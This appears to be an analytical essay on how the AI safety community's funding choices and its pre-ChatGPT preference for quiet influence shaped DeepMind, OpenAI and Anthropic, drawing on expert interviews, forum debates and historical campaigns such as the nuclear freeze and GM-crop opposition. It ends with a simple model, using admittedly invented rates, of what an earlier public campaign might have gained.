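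### Who paid for Anthropic?

Anthropic has the closest ties to the AI safety community. Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he and several colleagues left OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that they left partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Tallinn, who had met Amodei through MIRI, contacted him as soon as he heard about the departure. He led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz also contributed.

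Tallinn had doubts even then. He thought it was great to have a safety-focused company, but said "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development. He argued for putting someone he trusted on the board and suggested Muehlhauser, who later served on it. The computer scientist Wei Dai declined a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and worried that owning shares would bias his thinking.

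Tallinn has since argued that his money made little difference, because well-known AI researchers can easily raise funds and ordinary venture capitalists would have invested instead. That view is convenient for an investor, but it's reasonable for the first round, since other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did find venture capital. He did think it plausible that having investors who cared about safety had helped Anthropic recruit at first.

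That argument is less convincing for the next round. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruism, bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic. That was four times the entire first round, and ChatGPT had not yet set off the investment boom. Inflection AI, which Hoffman and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had just started, raised $225 million at about the same time, so Anthropic could probably have raised a large sum elsewhere. But perhaps it would not have raised as much, and other investors might have wanted voting rights.

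| Company | Early money from worried people, or through their contacts | First very large sum from a technology company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | £1.4 million from Thiel (2010), then smaller stakes for Tallinn and Musk | About $600 million from Google, which bought the company (2014) |
| OpenAI | Less than $45 million from Musk (from 2015), $30 million from Open Philanthropy (from 2017) | $1 billion from Microsoft (2019) |
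| Anthropic | $124 million in a round led by Tallinn (2021), $500 million from FTX (2022) | $300 million from Google (by early 2023) |

Early money can matter more than its size suggests, because a company has to survive long enough for Google or Microsoft to notice it. But the amount of corporate money also shows how much interest in AI existed outside the safety community.

### Would AGI have come later without them?

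Much of the technology came from people the community had not influenced. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry, and the result convinced large companies that neural networks worked. Google bought the three researchers' tiny company in 2013 for a reported $44 million.

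Hinton did not need anyone's warnings or encouragement to work on AI. Bostrom once asked him why he did the research if he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Google researchers also invented the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. OpenAI used it to build the first GPT model the next year. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer, points out that a university lab could in theory have done the same, since training a language model then took only a handful of specialised chips.

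OpenAI's less inevitable contribution was its willingness to make the models very large. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Amodei's team pushed for this, while DeepMind, by Mallaby's account, underestimated how much scale would help. Google built its own chatbots but didn't release them to the public. Some critics of Anthropic therefore think that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

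Falling costs put a rough limit on that estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years, and that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of about 3.7 each year (1.32 × 2.83). At that rate, a rival willing to spend only a tenth as much as OpenAI would have caught up with GPT-3 about 21 months later.

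The real delay could have been longer. The calculation assumes that somebody else wanted to build such a model, and that methods would have improved as fast without OpenAI, which developed some of them. It also leaves out how each company helped prompt the founding of the next. Without DeepMind, Google might have looked less threatening to Musk, and without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic. A delay of one to several years seems plausible, but a delay of decades seems unlikely given what Google and the universities were already doing.

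Even a short delay might have been valuable to people who thought safety research needed more time. The companies may also have affected how AI arrived more than when it arrived. According to *Book review*, AI developers were fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer isn't convinced, and argues that Altman and Musk started it for reasons that had nothing to do with competition from China.

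### Would publicity have been any safer?

Some of the influence that critics blame on private outreach came from books that anyone could buy. Legg got his forecast from Kurzweil's book, and Bostrom's book impressed Altman. Transformer concludes that the field's fear that attracting attention could start a race "wasn't paranoid". Legg shared that fear in 2011, when he said awareness of AI risk was too low but raising it could be a "double edged sword", because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

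Private contacts mattered more in other ways. Yudkowsky's introduction led to Thiel's investment in DeepMind, Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans privately, and Tallinn knew Amodei through MIRI. But DeepMind's contact with Thiel came in 2010, several years before the quiet approach became the norm, so it is a better argument against bringing AGI enthusiasts together than against avoiding public campaigns.

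The books and private conversations gave a worried millionaire little to do except fund research or build AI more carefully than Google. When Vicarious raised its money in 2012, a few members of the community suggested online that they could make unsafe AGI projects a public relations disaster or persuade programmers to refuse to work on them. They also suggested helping "good guys" win the race, which is what the founders and their backers chose to do.

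### Did worried founders make the companies more careful?

The main defence of these founders is that somebody was going to build AGI, and it is better if the people in charge take the danger seriously. If everyone who fears AI refuses to work on it, the remaining developers will on average care less about safety. Legg has led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety and used to raise the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Tallinn called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and said it had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns.

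Anthropic's delay also shows the limits of the defence, because the rumour that it was about to release a chatbot was enough to make OpenAI hurry. A company that is careful with its own products can still raise the risk from other companies' products by being a credible competitor. By April 2023, Tallinn had decided that his plan had failed. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful company, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

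The founders' attempts to constrain themselves haven't worked well either. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists failed governance experiments, including an independent panel for DeepMind's health work and OpenAI's nonprofit board. In June 2026 Hassabis, who had once hoped for a single careful project, said AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He feared a race to the bottom among the leading labs and called for regulation that could keep up with the technology, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

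## How do people in the field now judge the quiet years?

Few people in the field say the AI safety community was well prepared for the attention it got in 2023, but there is disagreement about what it did wrong. Some blame the silence. Others blame low expectations of government, a lack of plans, or the habit of courting powerful people, and a few think the quiet years went rather well. Most of the people making these judgments are judging choices that they or their friends made.

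### What did 17 experts call mistakes?

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. One question was whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. McLean sorted the answers into themes, and one person could raise several.

| Mistake | How many of the 17 raised it |
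| --- | --- |
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring the three main AGI companies into existence | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Underrating the public and government policy | 3 |

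Only three people said that the field had underrated what public support and new laws could do. The six who wanted better communication didn't necessarily want more of it. Four people complained that some voices, such as Yudkowsky's, were too extreme or too weird. David Krueger instead thought that people were too scared to say "AI might take over".

One person supported a pause, and three thought campaigning for one was a mistake. Nora Belrose, one of the three, expected that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models, make progress more sudden once it ended, and push research to places with looser rules.

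These numbers don't measure what the field as a whole believes. McLean chose people for their seniority and for a spread of opinions and backgrounds, but also because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many participants criticised it. The question was open-ended, so the three are only those who thought of the public and policy unprompted and considered them important enough to mention. McLean also asked about mistakes, so people who thought the quiet approach had been right had little reason to say so. Even if McLean had chosen 17 people at random and asked them directly, three agreeing would be consistent with anywhere from about 4% to 43% of the field agreeing.

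Transformer reads a little too much into the interviews when it cites them as a sign that insiders already knew they were too cut off from the public. Of the eight interviewees who complained about insularity, two were thinking mainly of the field's distance from AI ethics researchers, two of its distance from academia, and two of its distance from the social sciences and other disciplines. Only the other two complained mainly about how the field sounds to ordinary people. They disliked jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

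### Did silence leave a vacuum?

Transformer makes the fullest case that staying quiet did harm. It argues that by working behind the scenes, the community left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals have since filled. Secrecy also caused distrust. A former Biden official told *Politico* that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". Akshyae Singh of the Frame Fellowship said that everyone else mostly asked, "Who are you guys?"

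Holly Elmore agrees, and is harsher about motives. She told McLean that people in AI safety unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical, so that the best way to save the world would be work they already enjoyed. She suspected they had kept the field insular on purpose. Some had complained to her that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving and that the field was less fun than it used to be. She also condemned "elite shady back-room deals", her term for plans to influence the first AGI by getting into powerful positions at the right companies.

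The industry seems to have organised mainly in response to AI bills, rather than because nobody was there to stop its lobbyists, as the word "vacuum" suggests. Silence can explain why the other side was weak in 2023, when PauseAI's first British protest consisted of two people. By Gage's count, groups favouring regulation outspent the industry's super PACs in the 2026 midterms, although Leading the Future claimed to have raised far more than either side spent. Silence may therefore have delayed the community in building a constituency by several years, if people would have listened earlier.

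### Did the quiet work make 2023 possible?

One user in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* rejected the question's premise. The user thought public communication had gone well since ChatGPT because of 20 years of groundwork by effective altruists and the LessWrong community. As evidence, the user cited the extinction statement's credible signatories, sympathetic articles in nearly every mainstream Western newspaper, polls showing a receptive public, and British government money. In the user's view, the outcome was an utter failure only for people who, like Yudkowsky, thought nothing short of strict international treaties would be enough.

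Another LessWrong commenter supported this by imagining a different 2023, in which ChatGPT convinced everyone that AI was helpful, safe and easy to align. Officials would then have wanted to speed up its benefits, and no industry leader or respected academic would have been willing to call it an extinction risk in public. The commenter thought this outcome was quite plausible, and that people concerned about AI safety were part of the reason it didn't happen.

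Others doubt that the groundwork made so much difference. A long-time sceptic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The AI people have been right a lot* pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had popularised the idea of dangerous superintelligent machines decades earlier. AI was improving so fast that the Pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements anyway. This fits the polls, since more than two in five Americans were already worried in 2015. But films can't explain why officials who wanted to test models for extreme risks in 2023 could find people who knew how.

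The case of the most famous signatories is less clear. A commenter who worked at OpenAI in 2023 suggested that, as a rule of thumb, the more seriously people take AGI, the more seriously they take AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had become more concerned after they began to take AGI more seriously. If so, AI progress made them more concerned, although the arguments were already available when they looked for them.

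This defence also has a gap, because much of the groundwork it credits was public. Sympathetic journalists could read blogs, *Superintelligence* and Kelsey Piper's articles. A person can credit that writing for the success of 2023 and still regret that nobody built a campaign on it.

A weakness of relying on insiders also came up in the thread. The user who rejected the premise called the collapse of FTX, the exchange run by a major effective altruist donor, a public relations catastrophe. Ras1513, who had started the thread, doubted that the public connected FTX with AI at all. The other user agreed, but replied that journalists and officials did make the connection, and that this had seriously damaged the credibility of the community's most powerful institutions with the people they needed. Enough credibility remained to work with, but a movement with broader support would have had less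 to lose from one donor's fraud.

Some people defend the quiet years on the ground that the community would have run a public campaign badly. One participant in the thread thought it had done astonishingly well for "contrarian weirdos with below-average social skills". The basic case for worrying about AI is simple, this person wrote, but LessWrong users get excited about exotic theories of decision-making and consciousness that are much harder to defend, so more popular material from them would have done more harm than good. A commenter on McLean's interviews likewise thought the early focus on technical work might have been correct, because the people involved had so little political talent. Politically minded people joined later, and that may have been the right time to start.

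This argument is reasonable against sending mathematicians to do television interviews, but weaker against hiring people who are good at them, which donors could have paid for. The community also had at least one gifted populariser in Yudkowsky, who had drawn many people in with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that anyone could read online.

### Were people too pessimistic about governments?

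In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused the community of lying. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a subsequent discussion between two LessWrong users, habryka and OliviaJ, about how honest advocates ought to be. In the comments, the OpenAI employee with the rule of thumb about AGI argued instead that people who expected doom had been "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT" and had not learned enough from being wrong.

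The commenter wasn't saying that they should have campaigned earlier, and thought the wave of interest in regulation wasn't feasible until ChatGPT had made people take AGI seriously. In the commenter's view, the mistake was to assume that governments would do nothing useful even then. The commenter also criticised people working in Washington for being too slow to speak plainly once they had the chance, and thought that at least one person with solid Washington credentials should have been publicly and seriously worried about an AI takeover. Jason Matheny was perhaps the obvious candidate, but when a senator asked him about the risk from AGI, he said he didn't know.

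Jamie Bernardi, one of the three people who told McLean that the field had underrated policy, traced the pessimism to a general mistrust of governments, little faith that people can solve coordination problems, and a dislike of consensus views. High estimates of the risk may also have contributed. The policy worker in the 2023 thread said that people in Washington tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5–10%, compared with 30% or more on LessWrong. Someone who puts it at 5% can see a lot of value in a modest rule that makes AI somewhat safer in the other 95% of cases, while someone who expects disaster will probably consider the same rule a waste of time.

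One person who replied to the OpenAI employee admitted to having been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, believing that AI would never produce a moment alarming enough to change the politics. This person now thought that belief was false, but still defended part of the old attitude. In their view, effective altruists had been keen to get into positions of power without being clear, even to themselves, that they had no policies to carry out once there. The person could respect someone who admitted this and was leaving the question for later. They also thought it was still unclear how much pessimism was right, since governments might yet do something catastrophically counterproductive.

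Three years later, both views have some support. The pessimists were wrong that governments wouldn't pay attention. Governments acted, and the rules for large developers in California and the EU go further than a pessimist in 2019 would have predicted. But Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months and no government has agreed to a pause, so the pessimists may still be right that attention wouldn't be enough.

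### Could they have stayed quiet and still prepared?

Ras1513 had asked why nobody prepared for the day when staying quiet stopped making sense, not why the community had kept quiet. The question specifically excluded campaigning before the public was interested. The thread's opening post described what a decade of preparation could have included, such as media training, materials for every level of education, answers to every common objection, and contacts in Washington. Its model was the Federalist Society, a network of conservative American lawyers that spent decades helping its members into influential positions.

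Ben Cottier made a similar point to McLean. He thought the AI safety community should have been better prepared for the "reckoning moment" when AI risk went mainstream, with clearer arguments and reasonable responses to objections. This view appeals to people on both sides because they can accept it without changing their minds about publicity.

The main objection in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* was that people had to prepare for many possible futures, and the one that happened looks obvious only now. This is a good reason not to have drafted a detailed bill in 2016, but it is less convincing for a clear book or a trained spokesperson, which would have been useful in almost any future where the public became interested. These also wouldn't have cost much. One participant wanted a donor to have spent up to $1 million on accessible books, which is a little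 over 2% of the just under $44 million that Open Philanthropy gave to MIRI, OpenAI and groups at universities in 2017.

Money wasn't the only constraint, since people at the Future of Humanity Institute also had nobody to test public messages. Ras1513 accepted this and said a big lesson of the thread was how few people had been available. When told that hardly anyone could have seen the change coming before the GPT models, Ras1513 asked whether that wouldn't still have left two or three years.

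Ras1513 also blamed condescension. Most people had a rough picture of dangerous AI from Skynet, the murderous computer network in *The Terminator*, and thought it obvious that nobody should build such a thing. LessWrong users knew the picture was technically wrong. So, in Ras1513's parody, they set out to make the subject accessible and wrote a 5,000-word blog post that required years of background knowledge.

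### Was courting powerful people the real mistake?

Richard Ngo, who worked on alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI before becoming independent, thinks the community chose the wrong allies. He told McLean that AI safety was too "structurally power-seeking". It tried to raise a lot of money, gain influence in companies and governments, and keep information secret, and outsiders couldn't easily tell this from a plain pursuit of power. He wanted the field to earn legitimacy by being open and competent and by explaining the risks in a way the public could follow.

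Ngo (2026) makes the argument through history in *What just happened?*. In his account, the community implicitly reasoned that impressive people build impressive companies, so it should recruit such people. He thinks evidence against this appeared early, when prestigious people discussed AGI less sensibly than many anonymous commenters on LessWrong, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman responded to the warnings by founding another AGI company.

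Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy then repeated the error. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, but the lack of impressive endorsements put him off. He changed his mind after prestigious figures praised *Superintelligence*. By Ngo's account, he then directed most of the money to prestigious institutions and little to the people who had originally made the case. In 2017 MIRI got $3.75 million, an eighth of the grant to OpenAI.

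On this view, a book can be as much of a mistake as a private meeting. Ngo counts *Superintelligence* as a bid for prestige, though an understandable one. He prefers Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, which had no prestige and attracted more people who could think clearly about alignment. He doesn't recommend lobbying either. His list of current strategies likely to repeat old mistakes, quoted in the reply *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, begins with trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously.

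Wei Dai objected that people who chased prestige weren't the only ones with bad strategies. Around 2013, MIRI itself planned to have a small team build a self-improving friendly AI, and a larger grant might have paid for that. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to work out the theory. Another commenter thought that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that telling more people how important AGI was would inevitably lead some of them to race. If so, it isn't clear that there was a better option. Ngo's history details what people did, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had kept away from rich and powerful people.

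### How far should anyone trust these verdicts?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as having been predictable once it has happened. A participant in the 2023 thread complained that Ras1513's question ignored it, and Ras1513 added a note at the top saying that the answer was obvious only in retrospect. Giving more weight to what people wrote beforehand can help protect against this bias. Zach Freitas-Groff asked in 2017 whether the field should reach out to the public, and the Existential Risk Observatory started doing so in 2021, so at least the possibility was visible at the time. Hindsight can mislead defenders too. The summits and safety institutes of 2023 surprised many of them, but they may now be tempted to treat these as what the plan was for.

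Self-interest is harder to correct for. The company researcher who had preferred detailed conversations to public debate judged that this plan "has fared pretty well", and added that there wouldn't be much public evidence of it. Private advice leaves few traces, so that may well be true, but it means nobody else can check the judgment. The OpenAI employee made a similar point, that people in Washington can't talk about their part in big successes and so get too little credit. The employee also thought the community had been too pessimistic about OpenAI's strategy of releasing models gradually, and disclosed the conflict of interest. Elmore leads a protest group and thinks the field should have gone to the public.

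People also overlook work outside their own circle. Ras1513 had assumed that most of what mattered happened on LessWrong or at MIRI, and was encouraged to learn about the people in Washington. In April 2025 another user asked *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?* Someone checked the site's recent AI posts and found that 34% were clearly relevant to governance.

Statements that go against a person's own record are more useful, and people have made them in both directions. The policy pessimist conceded a factual error. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had long treated persuading the general public as a distraction, now spend much of their time on it. Zvi Mowshowitz went the other way in 2025, deciding he had been wrong to be glad about the pause letter. Ngo acknowledged that readers could see him as "talking my book", because he now does the kind of theoretical research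 he says donors neglected. But he had been fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in the field.

The discussion of *What just happened?* shows how hard it is to turn regret into a rule. One commenter admitted to joining too often in things that seemed inevitable anyway, and asked where to draw the line, such as whether people who fear AI should refuse to use ChatGPT, or dismiss superintelligence as hype in the hope of bursting the investment bubble. Another answered that a five-year-old would know what to do: say true things, don't strategically hide your views, and don't found companies that make AI more capable. A third doubted that simple rules would prevent self-deception, because people can pick a convenient rule as easily as a convenient forecast. People who value integrity still disagree about whether honesty means never lying or always giving an accurate impression of the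 important facts.

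## Could a public campaign have worked before ChatGPT?

A public campaign before ChatGPT could probably have recruited supporters and trained organisers, but it probably wouldn't have won binding rules for AI developers. It would have been most useful in 2023, when governments suddenly wanted to act and hardly anyone was organised to press them. Its usefulness would have depended mainly on how many early supporters stayed until then and what they had learned to do.

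### What would have stood in the way?

A campaign would have had to compete with problems people already felt. A commenter in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* wrote that for 15 years the economy and health care had been "orders of magnitude more salient" to the average person than the risk from AGI. Nothing had suggested this would change so suddenly. The commenter was surely right about voters, but AI ranked low with them after ChatGPT too. In mid-2026 only 6% of American voters named it as one of their top two issues, yet governments had already acted in 2023. Low salience would have stopped an early campaign from swinging elections, but not from recruiting a committed minority.

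A bigger obstacle was that campaigners before ChatGPT had no product they could ask people to stop using, so they could only describe future machines. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, people in the field took notice, but another commenter recalled that the public and governments mostly overlooked it. GPT-3 came out in 2020, in the middle of the Covid pandemic.

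Spray cans show how much difference a product makes to the public's response to a risk. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, the gases in many of them, could damage the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most uses of CFCs in them, seven years before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The danger was still theoretical, but people had the product at home and could easily do without it.

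Policy requests could also have become outdated, as defenders of the quiet years say. But a broad demand, such as requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, would have stayed relevant much longer than a detailed bill.

The few people available also lacked political skill. In the comments on Euan McLean's *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (2024), a reader guessed that the early members of MIRI and its sister organisation were 1.5 standard deviations below average in political aptitude. If aptitude follows a bell curve, that would put them below about 93% of people. Although nobody measured this, it is a fair reason not to have let that group run a campaign. Hired campaigners would still have needed AI specialists to check what they said, and specialists had little time.

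One person in the 2023 thread worried about what would happen if a campaign succeeded. If 10% of Americans, about 30 million people, decided that AI deserved their attention far more than anything else, this person expected more than 30,000 of them, or one in a thousand, to be too unpredictable. That figure is again a guess, but the attack on Sam Altman's home shows that one person can do harm. However, any growing movement faces this danger, and a campaign that had started small in 2015 would have had more time to establish rules against violence before it grew large.

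### Were there people to recruit?

Many people already told pollsters in 2015 and 2019 that they were worried about AI. One commenter thought a populist movement openly opposed to AI could have millions of supporters, but that a smaller, more powerful elite might defeat or ignore it.

Worry alone doesn't slow AI development. Somebody in the thread quoted the novelist Bruce Sterling, who had pointed out that a thousand science fiction novels and killer robot films had warned people about such machines with hardly any effect. A campaign would have had to get people with a vague fear to join, which is difficult even now. In 2026, after hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot, Transformer wrote that protests against future superintelligence "can only rally so many people".

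The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots shows that people could organise around AI before ChatGPT. A group of human rights and disarmament organisations launched it in 2013 to seek a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. It gained member groups in dozens of countries, and governments began discussing the subject at the United Nations in 2014, but they had not agreed on a treaty by the time ChatGPT came out. A campaign about extinction would probably have grown more slowly, because a killer robot is much easier to picture than an AGI, and some of the campaign's leaders had already worked on the treaty banning landmines.

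### Would the public have lost interest?

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a social problem tends to rise and fall in a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. He had the environment in mind, but thought the pattern was common. It has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, experts may be alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. The public discovers the problem, often after dramatic events, and is both alarmed and confident that somebody can solve it.
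3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. Interest declines.
5. The problem enters a long limbo in which interest occasionally returns.

Simonpoli (2023), summarizing the theory, gives several reasons for the decline in the fourth stage. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened by the changes a solution would require, and others get bored, especially if a newer issue has just reached its second stage.

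AI risk was in the pre-problem stage for nearly all of the quiet years. On Downs's theory, a campaign that alarmed the public in 2016 might have used up people's interest by 2022. Something like this happened with the environment. In April 1995, seven years after the greenhouse effect had become front-page news, Meadows (1995) complained that journalists discussed the environment only on Earth Day. She described how reporters exaggerate a new danger until everyone is frightened, then look for people who doubt it. She correctly expected the subject to come back.

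Campaigners only partly control how an issue develops in the news. In Nisbet's (2006) model, lobbying the media is one factor among several, such as journalists' need for a story and competition from other issues. Between 2015 and 2022, competing issues included Brexit, Donald Trump's first presidency and the pandemic.

But Downs thought that problems which had been through the cycle nearly always got more attention afterwards than before the public discovered them. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested a version of this claim by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In five policy areas, including defence and welfare, this activity averaged 66% higher after the busiest decade than before it.

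The pattern has exceptions in Peters and Hogwood's own data. Changes to housing agencies were about as common after their peak in the 1940s as before it, and changes to public works agencies fell from 16 in the 1930s to none in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood also counted government bodies, which, unlike volunteer groups, have budgets and paid staff to carry them through years when public interest is low. Their results therefore support using early attention to set up institutions more than they support holding early rallies.

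AI risk got a small burst of attention in 2014 and 2015, with Bostrom's bestseller and the Future of Life Institute's first open letter. This brought research money and a bigger network of researchers, but no members, because nobody had asked the public to join anything.

### Why did the nuclear freeze campaign grow so fast?

The nuclear freeze campaign is the most encouraging precedent for people who think the AI safety community should have organised early. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, she worried that the peace movement was dividing its energies, and she wanted a proposal that could unite it and reach a wider audience. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the proposal had to be "simple, effective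 and bilateral".

The freeze proposal was new because it was bilateral. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) explains that most earlier campaigns had tried to get one country to give up its weapons by itself. Forsberg told a meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear coalition, that most Americans would agree with a freeze if it applied to both sides.

Forsberg had an existing peace movement to build on. Peace group leaders urged her to write a formal proposal, and she sent drafts to leading activists for comment, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her institute published it in April 1980 with three established peace organisations, including the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group founded in 1917. She and the activist George Sommaripa also drew up a four-year plan to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then "Middle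 America", and only after that take the issue into elections.

The proposal attracted little notice until that November, when voters in three state senate districts in Massachusetts backed it. Americans elected Ronald Reagan the same day, and his administration's military build-up and loose talk about nuclear war frightened many people. Support for the freeze reached 72% in polls, according to Common Dreams (2018). In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history at the time.

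The freeze campaign took 26 months to get from a four-page document to that crowd. PauseAI took three and a half years to get from its founding to a march of about 1,000 people. Part of the difference is that everybody knew nuclear weapons existed and what they had done to Hiroshima. The freeze campaign also began with experienced organisers and mailing lists from groups that had worked on peace for decades. Those groups mattered a great deal, and the proposal was less than a year old when it won its first votes.

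This evidence lends some support to both sides. It supports the view that organisation has to exist before the public becomes alarmed, but it also suggests that a campaign can rely on other groups for that organisation. Forsberg did so, much as the Irreplaceable campaign drew on unions and climate groups in 2026. In 2015, few unions or churches had any interest in AI, so the AI safety community had much less existing organisation to draw on.

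The campaign never achieved a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984, the final year of Forsberg's plan. Historians still argue about how far the movement pushed him towards the arms treaty he signed with the Soviet Union in 1987. Even a campaign with old organisations, a simple demand and 72% support may succeed only indirectly.

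### What did climate campaigners have before 1988?

Before 1988, people who worried about climate change were in much the same position as the AI safety community before ChatGPT. Scientists had largely worked out the danger. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 3°C. Senators held hearings in 1986, and a handful of people at environmental groups lobbied officials about warming. Those groups had large memberships, but most members had joined over pollution, wildlife or nuclear power.

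In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the world was warming and that this wasn't natural variation. He had testified two years earlier to much less effect. This time his warning made front pages, and within months the United Nations had created a scientific panel to advise governments. Countries agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions.

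The quiet preparation mattered, since governments could not have assembled that panel so quickly without an existing network of scientists. It produced expert bodies and promises, much like those in AI in 2023. Industry groups set up a lobby against emission limits in 1989, before there was much of a climate movement to oppose it.

It is doubtful that a mass climate movement in 1985 would have won binding limits. Millions of people marched for the climate in 2019, and global emissions were still rising several years later. Limiting fossil fuels is expensive whenever a campaign begins, and the same may be true of limiting AI.

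### Why did opponents of GM crops win in Europe but not America?

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops got something close to what PauseAI wants. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004, and by 1999 big British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

Activists had been preparing for years. In the 1980s the American campaigner Jeremy Rifkin went to court to delay the first outdoor tests of genetically modified bacteria, and Green parties and environmental groups in Europe were already hostile to the technology. Shoppers did not share this hostility. In 1996 British supermarkets introduced a tomato purée labelled as made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well.

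Two events that year changed the public mood. In March the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. In the autumn the first American GM soybeans arrived in Europe mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained GM soy. Environmental groups were ready with an explanation and a simple request to supermarkets.

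American activists had started at least as early, yet American farmers planted GM crops widely and the government never stopped approving them, so preparation can't explain why Europe was different. Europeans had recently lost trust in their food regulators. The EU had also required official approval for GM releases since 1990, so governments that opposed new crops could block them by withholding approval. That requirement may be the most useful detail for AI. If an early campaign had won a licensing rule while few people cared, later campaigners could have used it.

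Most scientific bodies have since judged approved GM foods to be as safe as other food, so the opponents' success doesn't mean they were right. Their success depended on a product that people could refuse to buy, which AI campaigners did not have before ChatGPT.

### How much would an early start have been worth?

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. All its rates are invented. Suppose that a campaign begins eight years before ChatGPT and recruits 10,000 supporters a year, and that a fixed share of its existing supporters leaves each year. If 10% leave, it has 10,000 supporters after one year and 19,000 after two, made up of 9,000 who stayed and 10,000 who are new. If the share who leave is *r*, the number after eight years is:

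10,000 × (1 − (1 − *r*)⁸) ÷ *r*

Suppose that after ChatGPT, any campaign can recruit 50,000 people a year. The early campaign's head start is then the time a new campaign would need to recruit as many people as the early one already has.

| | 10% leave each year | 50% leave each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters when ChatGPT comes out | About 57,000 | About 20,000 |
| Head start over a new campaign | About 14 months | About 5 months |
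| Early supporters still there four years later | About 37,000 | About 1,200 |

When half its supporters leave every year, the campaign almost stops growing at 20,000 supporters and barely grows in its last few years, because it loses about as many people as it recruits.

A fourteen-month head start from eight years of effort would have mattered, because governments made most of their early decisions within thirteen months of ChatGPT's release. The campaign would have begun with as many supporters as a new one could recruit by the end of January 2024. By then Britain had held its summit, Biden had signed his order and EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. A five-month head start would also have helped, since a new campaign would have taken until the end of April 2023 to catch up, just before Rishi Sunak changed direction. If half the supporters left each year, the early start would hardly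 matter by December 2026.

The assumption of 10,000 recruits a year is probably generous. PauseAI's largest protest before the summer of 2026 drew 300 people, even though the group could point to ChatGPT. If an early campaign had recruited 1,000 a year, its head start would have shrunk to about six weeks with low losses and two weeks with high losses.

So far the model has only counted supporters. Suppose that one in a hundred early supporters also becomes an organiser who can recruit 50 people a year once the public is interested. The campaign with 57,000 supporters then has about 570 organisers, who recruit 28,500 people in the first year after ChatGPT. Its lead over a new campaign grows to about 80,000, even after losing a tenth of its early supporters. With 50% losses, the organisers recruit just enough people to replace those who leave, and the lead stays at 20,000.

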